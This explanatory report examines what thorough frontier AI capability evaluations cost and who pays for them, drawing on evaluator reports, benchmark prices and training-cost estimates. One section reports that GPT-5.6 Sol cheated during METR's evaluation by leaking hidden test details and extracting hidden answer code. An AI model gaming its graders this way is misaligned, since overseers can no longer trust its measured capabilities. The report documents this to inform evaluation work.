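# The cost of thorough frontier AI capability evaluations and who should pay for them

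## What a capability evaluation is, who runs it and who pays for it today

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its day, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, and nobody specifies in advance what the finished model will be able to do. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or do a week of a programmer's work without help. Evaluators use other tests to study how a model tends to behave, because a model may be able to write malicious code and yet refuse nearly every request for it.

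The results inform decisions about release. If a developer finds strong hacking or biology skills in a new model, it can make the model decline certain requests from the general public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, and then test again. Testing a model before the public gets it is called pre-deployment evaluation. Some evaluators now think this is too late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, calls external release "no longer the important barrier for harm", and evaluators who share this view want outside testing to start during training.

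### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI let the evaluators query the final model and a "railfree" version of it (presumably one without the usual refusals), and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works out an answer.

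METR already had a set of tasks, the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Each task needs an instruction, a computer environment and a way to score the result, and someone has to write and check all of this before the test. The evaluator who runs the test doesn't have to write the tasks. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI companies as possible authors. Realistic material can be hard to get. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

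A language model by itself only produces text. To use tools and work through many steps as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results so that the model can write the next command. METR used a common scaffold design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that evaluators spend on prompts, tools and compute to draw out a model's best performance. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or only because the scaffold was clumsy or the budget tight, and the score alone doesn't show which. In EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a catalogue of published benchmark results, scores diverged across set-ups in 475 of the 2,761 groups where they could be compared, or about one in six. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends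 scaffolds like those that people would use in real applications, with a similar trade-off between cost and performance.

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so evaluators run multiple rollouts. Each one adds to the inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model. Providers usually price inference per million tokens (the pieces of text that the model reads or writes). METR built its own platform, Hawk, to run evaluations in the cloud at what its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "massive scale".

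The Sol evaluation ran into trouble at the grading stage. In one task, Sol packaged code into its interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests used to check them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calls this cheating and normally marks it as failure. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on that scaffold.

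This mattered so much because of how METR states its results. METR compares a model's success rate with how long tasks take a human. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. Sol's time horizon had three very different values, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
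|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

The main problem is missing data on long tasks. After METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It considers none of the three figures robust. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this main finding on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so an outside evaluation of this size still relied partly on the developer's data.

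The last step is the report. Under Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should document their method, the exact configuration of the model and the uncertainty of the result, and withhold details that could help someone misuse the model. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusion as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

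### Questions, agents and people

Many evaluations are much simpler than this. A question-and-answer benchmark, such as MMLU-Pro or Humanity's Last Exam, is a fixed list of questions with known answers. The model answers each question and a program marks the replies, with no computer environment or long chain of actions. Even so, write-ups often lack the detail needed to repeat the test. EvalEval reports that 78% of the results in its catalogue are missing at least one detail of the set-up, most often the length of output or the settings that control how the model picks its words.

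An agent benchmark gives the model a task to complete. Examples include METR's time-horizon suite and MirrorCode, which METR made with the research institute Epoch AI. In MirrorCode, the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR, current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. In early 2026, METR also set eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

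Studies with human participants measure what people do with a model's help. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. A benchmark score could not have shown this, because the error was in the developers' judgement of the tools.

Agent tests and human studies resemble real use more closely than a list of questions does, but their results are noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that expanding the scope from a model to a system, and then to several agents together, adds sources of variance at each step. Evaluators who want a firm answer therefore need more rollouts or more participants.

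### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams run most of the evaluations that appear in public documents. These teams can test unfinished versions of a model and don't have to negotiate for access. Few organisations outside the companies do this work. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen worldwide.

The best-known outside evaluators are specialist research groups, most of them nonprofits. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers' intentions. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Among the commercial firms, Vals AI builds benchmarks for industry-specific work, and Faculty, the specialist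 AI business of the consultancy Accenture, tests safeguards inside Anthropic.

Governments have their own evaluation institutes. Britain's, UK AISI, has built a large evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, under its earlier name, it agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI, which would then run them for developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presents this arrangement as a way to spare the government a costly testing operation of its own.

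Outsiders mostly test models at the developer's invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says participation is voluntary and limited to a few developers, and METR's record fits that description. Of the 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement were all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download. So far, the law does little to change this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, but the auditor need not test what a model can do.

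A developer that invites outside evaluators also sets their timetable. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and narrowed its work to fit, but it got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reports. Other outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities.

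Access has widened since then at two companies at least. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff a desk and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information from what they publish but has no other veto. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that give them the model checkpoints, source code and training data each assessment requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes this access but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

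Each kind of evaluator has its own source of funding. Developers pay their own teams. METR relies on donations, though it also uses "significant free tokens" from the companies. Vals AI raised $40 million in a funding round in August 2026, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Taxpayers fund the government institutes.

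### A map of evaluators and funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), surveys evaluations across the industry using 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The researchers listed every evaluation the cards cited and traced each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they found, 68% were internal. Roughly 166 were external, or a little over two per system card.

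Developers use many of the same few outside evaluators, some of which take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would arise by chance in such a small field, but researchers found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce.

The 68% is a share of evaluations and doesn't directly measure spending, since a quick run of a question-and-answer benchmark counts as much as weeks of work with agents. The proportions are more than reversed in EvalEval's catalogue of over 134,000 benchmark results, where 92% come from third parties and 8% from developers. The two figures are compatible because anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it, whereas a system card records what the developer did, commissioned or permitted, and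 chose to mention.

That choice is the map's main weakness, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges that the visible network includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. The map misses evaluations that no system card cites and donors whom nobody names. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how companies decide what to publish. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, they examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and interviewed developers about them. They studied social effects such as bias and environmental impact, and left out joint work with METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. Still, the interviews showed that developers give disclosure low priority unless it helps a product's adoption or satisfies a compliance rule. If capability testing follows the same pattern, the true internal share could be well above or below 68%, and hidden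 funding could make the field more or less concentrated than it looks.

Knowing who runs and pays for evaluations today doesn't tell us whether anyone is spending enough. In a 2025 talk, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI put the price of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. How much such testing really costs and who should pay for it are still open questions. Anthropic, which already pays one of its outside evaluators, concedes in a statement quoted by CNBC that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

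## What a thorough evaluation costs, item by item

In a talk a few minutes long, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) expected big gains in AI capability over the next couple of years and thought that a thorough and timely evaluation of them would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". He attributed the expense to reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. On many tasks such a model does better the longer it reasons, and every extra token costs money, so an evaluator who wants to know the most it can do has to pay for a lot of reasoning. Cottier wanted evaluators to spend the money early, because a capability gets much cheaper to use soon after a model first has it.

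Cottier didn't break down the sum or say how many models it would cover, whether it was for one evaluator or the whole field, or whether it included salaries. Enough evaluators have since published their costs to allow a rough check.

His premise has held up well, at least for some kinds of work. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured agents' scores at token budgets ranging from low to very high. Performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's own hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. The budget also changed the headline result. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing one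 that takes a person 14 hours.

The same researchers found that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. As models move on to longer tasks, testing them costs more even if the price of a token stays the same.

Extra spending doesn't improve results on every benchmark. On HealthBench, which covers healthcare, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. Cottier's argument is therefore strongest for hacking, software and mathematics.

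### The price of one run

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same agent benchmarks on many models and tracks the cost of each run, provides one of the fullest public accounts of agent testing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per rollout and $4,444 per model. A separate researcher spent $46,000 reproducing the work, so the total looks about right.

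Individual runs vary in cost far more than these averages show. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general-purpose assistant, HAL's cheapest run cost $7.80 and its most expensive $2,829. Part of the difference comes from token prices, which were $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest comes from the scaffold and from how many tokens the evaluator lets the agent use.

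PaperBench costs more because its tasks are longer. The agent has to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each attempt with OpenAI's o1 model used about $400 of tokens, or $8,000 for the set. A smaller model, o3-mini, then grades the work against 8,316 criteria for $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total. Including some rented computing time, Hugging Face puts one full run at about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600, which is about twice the cost of the attempts themselves. Many groups couldn't afford the full version, so OpenAI also made one that skips running the code and costs about $4,200 to run.

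Some benchmarks have a minimum price that cheaper tokens can't lower. In MLE-Bench, the agent enters 75 machine learning competitions and trains real models for up to 24 hours in each. That takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, which costs $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. Tokens for o1-preview roughly double the bill.

| Benchmark | One run | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | all of its customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
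| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | all of its assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | 20 papers, without running the code | about $4,200 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, full procedure | about $9,500 |

These prices all come from Hugging Face and are mostly for models from 2024 and 2025. More recent figures come from two organisations that test nearly every major release. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a fixed set of tests, its Intelligence Index, on each new model. In April 2026, a full run cost about $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting and about $900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By September, according to the firm, the average cost per task across a full run was $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same overall score. An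 evaluator can spend less by lowering the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks. At low effort, Astra costs $0.82 per task but scores lower.

The ARC Prize Foundation pays for its own tests through the same kind of account, and its bills are much larger. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run at maximum effort cost $26,098. The same test cost nearly twice as much, $49,791, with reasoning switched off. A plausible explanation is that a model that plans less makes more moves, and each move uses tokens.

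Hacking tests are at the low end of the cost range. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside, paid up to $20 for most of its hard tasks and close to $100 for a few. Both organisations conclude that single attempts remain affordable and that the expense comes from running many tasks many times. At the average price, one pass through a suite of 78 tasks, the number in one of the institute's later analyses, would cost about $780, and eight passes about $6,240. Longer tasks will cost more. If the most expensive attempt cost about $60 and used all 50 million tokens, a task that needs a billion would cost about $1,200 per attempt at the same rate.

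Open-ended, real-world tasks can also bring unplanned costs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes for $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent about $975 checking for a decision. The researchers think a better scaffold could have cut the total by a factor of ten.

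### Paying for the same test eight times

Most of these prices cover only one rollout per task, which can't distinguish a dependable skill from a lucky run. Hugging Face cites an agent whose score on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, independently each time, it would have passed this stricter test on fewer than 2% of them. So it must have been quite reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and only repeated runs could show which.

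Eight runs would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to $320,000 and the cost of one model's PaperBench result from $9,500 to $76,000. HAL has paused testing new models to work on reliability.

Eight isn't a magic number. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe a way to choose the number from data. They run a model ten times on 100 randomly chosen questions and measure two kinds of variation. One is how much the result on the same question changes from run to run, averaged over the questions, which they write as E[σ²]. The other is how much the average result differs between questions, Var(x̄). They then look for a number of runs, K, large enough that

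E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". Beyond that point, more runs of the same questions add little, and an evaluator who wants a more precise score has to add new questions instead.

Suppose a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its results don't change between runs, so E[σ²] is zero and one run is enough. Now suppose a second model has a 50% chance of solving each task. E[σ²] is then 0.25, and eight runs bring the left-hand side down to about 0.03. The two models have the same average score, but the second is far more expensive to measure. Agents on long tasks tend to be closer to the second case, since each step is another chance to go wrong.

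Many evaluators can't afford even one complete run. Abbas and her colleagues maintain inspect_evals, a public collection of over 70 evaluations built with UK AISI. Before they accept a new evaluation, a volunteer checks that it reproduces published results to within about five percentage points. Because of the cost, volunteers often run only 10 to 20% of the questions or stop after spending $100. Abbas and her colleagues acknowledge that these partial runs add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

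### Paying to find the ceiling

Elicitation is harder to budget for than the items above, where the evaluator knows in advance what to run. It requires spending until the model stops improving, and nobody knows beforehand when that will be.

METR (2026) describes a common practice, which its own time-horizon research followed, of giving the model enough tokens for its success rate to level off and reporting the score at that plateau. Evaluators can recognise a plateau only by paying for more tokens that don't improve the score. METR also points out that the method doesn't work if the score never levels off. In UK AISI's hacking tests on simulated computer networks, for example, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. On the institute's narrower hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number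 of percentage points. For example, if going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three take another 10 million tokens and the three after that another 20 million.

Irregular has suggested deciding when to stop by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, this figure is very high because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly goes to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Stopping at the lowest point makes sense for an evaluator who wants value for money, but one who wants to know whether a determined attacker could succeed at all may need to spend well beyond it.

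Evaluators can only find a good scaffold by trying several, which adds to the cost. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which the same tasks cost up to 33 times as much depending on how the agent was set up, and spending more didn't reliably improve results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

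Testing a model in only one scaffold can understate its capabilities. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark in two scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort in each scaffold, and the twelve prices it lists add up to about $358,500.

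Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. In the official run, a model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch ran five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems, with 2 of the 68. Epoch puts the cost of the run at roughly $20,000.

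Epoch then ran Astra again, less systematically, with bigger budgets and different agent set-ups. These runs raised the number of problems solved from 2 to 5 and the total cost elevenfold, to over $220,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom break down the spending in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The 14 attempts that produced a valid proof or disproof together cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Someone who already knows that Astra can settle problem 74 can have it do so again for between $47 and $271. Finding out which of the 68 problems it could solve cost hundreds of times as much. Evaluators pay for this search, which a user who copies the successful attempt can skip. Zvi similarly argues, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that a fair accounting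 would add the cost of any failed attempts to the $2,000 quoted for an earlier set of solutions.

Larger budgets and repeated attempts both seem to have helped. The three additional solutions cost at least $405, $363 and $617, so none would have fitted within the $300 limit, and two of the problems were solved in only one of three attempts. But Epoch changed the budget, the set-up and the number of attempts at the same time, so nobody can tell from these results what another $100,000 would buy. Spending $220,000 also did not establish how hard the problems are for AI in general. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by someone, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

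The official figure of $20,000 is also too low, because it is what the run would have cost if the $300 limit on each attempt had worked. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch's software metered the spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Attempts that reached the limit had really spent $545 to $572, and the whole run must have cost around $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom later adjusted the score by discounting one solution that had cost $405. An evaluator who tests a model before release can easily face the same problem and may not know the bill until the work is done.

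### People

Computers run the tests, but people write the tasks, measure how well humans do on them, and check the results. Few evaluators publish what this work costs, so most of the figures have to be estimated from the hours it takes.

METR's time-horizon suite had 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. METR had doubled the number of long tasks because models were completing the short ones. Even converting existing benchmarks takes 25 to 50 engineer-weeks per group at inspect_evals, where volunteers work in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under a technical manager.

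A score means little without a human result to compare it with, and skilled humans are expensive. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems, includes 71 attempts by human experts. If each attempt took the full eight hours, the total was 568 hours. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled programmers in another study. At that rate, the human baseline for RE-Bench would cost about $85,000. Running an agent once through the same seven problems costs $140 to $840 in computing time, not counting tokens.

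The gap extends beyond RE-Bench. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. At that rate, one human attempt costs as much as about 33 model attempts, and even running the model eight times costs only about a quarter as much as one human attempt. But evaluators can reuse the human result for later models until the tasks become too easy and need replacing.

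Members of the public charge less than experts, but their fees also add up. ARC Prize tested about 500 people on its games before it launched ARC-AGI-3. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. If each person came once, the session fees alone were about $57,500.

Studies of what people can do with a model's help need even more participants, or more of each participant's time. METR's trial of AI tools in software development had 16 developers at first and around 40 in the longer follow-up. One laboratory trial enrolled 153 novices. A laboratory trial needs bench space, materials and supervision for every participant, including those who work without a model, so cheaper tokens would hardly change its cost.

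Finally, someone has to read the results to catch problems like the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that METR ran into. HAL found several others. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. On two others, around 40% of runs hit errors in the test environment, and HAL had to withdraw one scaffold because it leaked data. Abbas and colleagues have people read the logs to make sure that an agent isn't failing because of a broken tool. Marking takes more work when no program can do it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another mathematics project, First Proof, in which 30 expert referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

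The best public clue to what a whole team costs is a fundraising appeal. In late 2025, METR told potential donors that each of its three main workstreams (capabilities, monitoring of AI systems, and industry-wide risk assessment) could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The capabilities workstream is the closest to the subject of Cottier's estimate, though it also includes research on how benchmark scores relate to real work. METR was describing what it would like to have, so $5 million is better read as the budget for an ambitious programme than as the minimum it needs.

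### A year's budget

The published prices are enough to estimate a simple annual budget for an evaluator that runs HAL's nine benchmarks and PaperBench eight times each on 30 new models a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's nine benchmarks, one model, one run | $40,000 ÷ 9 | $4,444 |
| The same, eight runs | $40,000 ÷ 9 × 8 | $35,556 |
| PaperBench, one model, eight runs | $9,500 × 8 | $76,000 |
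| Total for one model | $35,556 + $76,000 | $111,556 |
| Total for 30 models | $111,556 × 30 | about $3.3 million |

That's $3.3 million a year excluding salaries, which fits Cottier's "millions". But the total depends heavily on the assumptions. Running everything once instead of eight times would cut the cost for 30 models to about $418,000. Eight runs on only ten models would cost $1.1 million. Thirty models a year is a lot for one organisation, since METR's own list has 15 evaluations in three and a half years. PaperBench accounts for 68% of the $3.3 million, and without it, evaluating 30 models would cost $1.1 million. Cottier's figure is reasonable if an evaluator wants dependable results on many models, but too high if one run is enough.

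Staff could easily double the cost. At METR's assumed $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, one full-time evaluator costs $300,000 a year and a team of ten costs $3 million. Compute and staff together then cost a little over $6 million, roughly comparable to the $5 million METR wanted for one workstream.

The example also leaves out most of what makes a frontier model evaluation thorough. It doesn't include searching for a better scaffold, raising the budget until the score levels off, creating new tasks, measuring human baselines or running trials with participants. HAL and PaperBench cover coding, web browsing, customer service and research, so an evaluator worried about weapons or cyberattacks would need further tests. Hugging Face calls its prices lower bounds.

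List prices can also overstate the cost of an evaluation, because some evaluators, such as METR with its free tokens, don't always pay them. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well agents forecast real events over a long simulated period, found frontier models too expensive to run at the normal rate per token. It used the companies' coding subscriptions instead, at about $220 a month each. The normal rate might have cost ten times as much for the strongest models, by the paper's own guess. For the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, it paid by the token, at about $50 a run.

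The prices in the example are also old, and it's hard to say whether they overstate or understate current costs. The PaperBench figure is for o1, which nobody would now test as a frontier model. HAL's average mixes expensive models with very cheap ones, so it probably understates the cost of testing only the best. Token prices have moved both ways. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, which is 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol but less than the $15 and $75 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1. Astra also uses fewer tokens than Sol, so its cost per task on the Intelligence Index is only about 60% higher.

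The costs of whole runs are also hard to compare. In late 2025, running the Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1,498, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The $4,800 for Opus 4.7 a few months later is over three times as much, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Evaluators keep replacing tests that have become too easy with longer ones, so a price list for last year's benchmarks doesn't reflect the cost of running current ones.

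Adding newer benchmarks would raise the cost of evaluating one model in this example from $112,000 to about $484,000. Eight runs of ARC-AGI-3 at Astra's price of $26,098 per run would add about $209,000, and eight runs of the Erdős set at its intended limit of $300 a problem would add another $163,000. Evaluating 30 such models a year would cost $14.5 million. But most models are much cheaper to run than Astra. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, costs $0.18 per task on the Intelligence Index, about one-eighteenth of Astra's cost.

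## How evaluation spending compares with the cost of training and running models

Whether these sums are large depends on who pays them. Hugging Face writes that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for a frontier model that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. But it also warns that academic groups, government institutes and journalists who try to test frontier agents are now limited by money before technical skill.

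On the first reading, the $112,000 cost of testing one model is 0.1% to 0.2% of the cost of a training run in that price range. Including the newer benchmarks raises the testing cost to $484,000, or 0.5% to 1% of the training cost.

### What a training run costs

There is little public data on what models cost to train, so researchers have to estimate it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, began with the number of chips a developer used and how long it used them. A developer can use the same chips for many training runs, so the researchers charged each run only for the part of the hardware's value that it used up. They added 23% for the network that connects the chips, and then the electricity:

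training cost = chip-hours × hardware cost per chip-hour × 1.23 + energy

If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip loses $1 of value per hour, the chips lose $21.6 million of value over 21.6 million chip-hours. Including the network brings the cost to about $26.6 million, before electricity.

The researchers applied this method to 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Their full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for that rate. When the researchers priced the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates, the growth rate was similar, at 2.6, but the costs were about twice as high. They consider these cost estimates too high for many frontier models, because developers often own their chips.

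Neither method includes salaries. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the researchers added the cost of staff and of the experiments that led up to the final run. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The $112,000 also leaves out salaries, so it's fairest to compare it with the cost of the training run alone.

These results are from 2024, and growth seems to have sped up since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a cost rises about 43-fold in three years, compared with about fourteenfold at 2.4 times a year.

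The cost of the most expensive known training runs has grown more slowly than either rate suggests. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run to date in Epoch's database, in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive ones. Cottier and his colleagues expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, but it is unclear from the chart whether they will.

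If a current training run costs $300 million, a round figure chosen for illustration, the $112,000 evaluation costs about 0.04% as much and the $484,000 evaluation about 0.16%. If the run costs $1 billion, the shares fall to about 0.01% and 0.05%.

Those shares assume that evaluation costs stay constant while training costs rise, but evaluation costs will probably change too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. They found that the price of running frontier models on such tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. At the low end, evaluation costs would grow a little more slowly than training costs do at Epoch's latest rate. At the high end, evaluation's share would grow about fivefold each year, so a share of 0.1% would exceed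 2% within two years. The range is very wide and the data stop in November 2025, so it's hard to say which way the share is moving.

### Computing bills, revenue and data centres

The final training run accounts for a minority of a developer's compute spending on research and development, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The best source on the rest is the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026 in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for a planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

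*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, estimates the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The quarterly figure works out to about $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, the $3.3 million that would pay for a year of testing 30 models would cover about 45 minutes of Anthropic's compute, and the $14.5 million for the version with newer benchmarks would cover a little over three hours.

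Revenue is just as large, though some published figures are less reliable than others. Anthropic's filings with the American securities regulator show revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI has published no such filing. Its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, against costs of $34 billion, comes from leaked accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that the Financial Times verified these figures, but treats them as "reported, not filed". Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that the two companies' combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year, which is also unconfirmed because it includes OpenAI.

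Press figures of this kind have been close at least once. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was projecting revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, within 2% of the amount Anthropic later filed.

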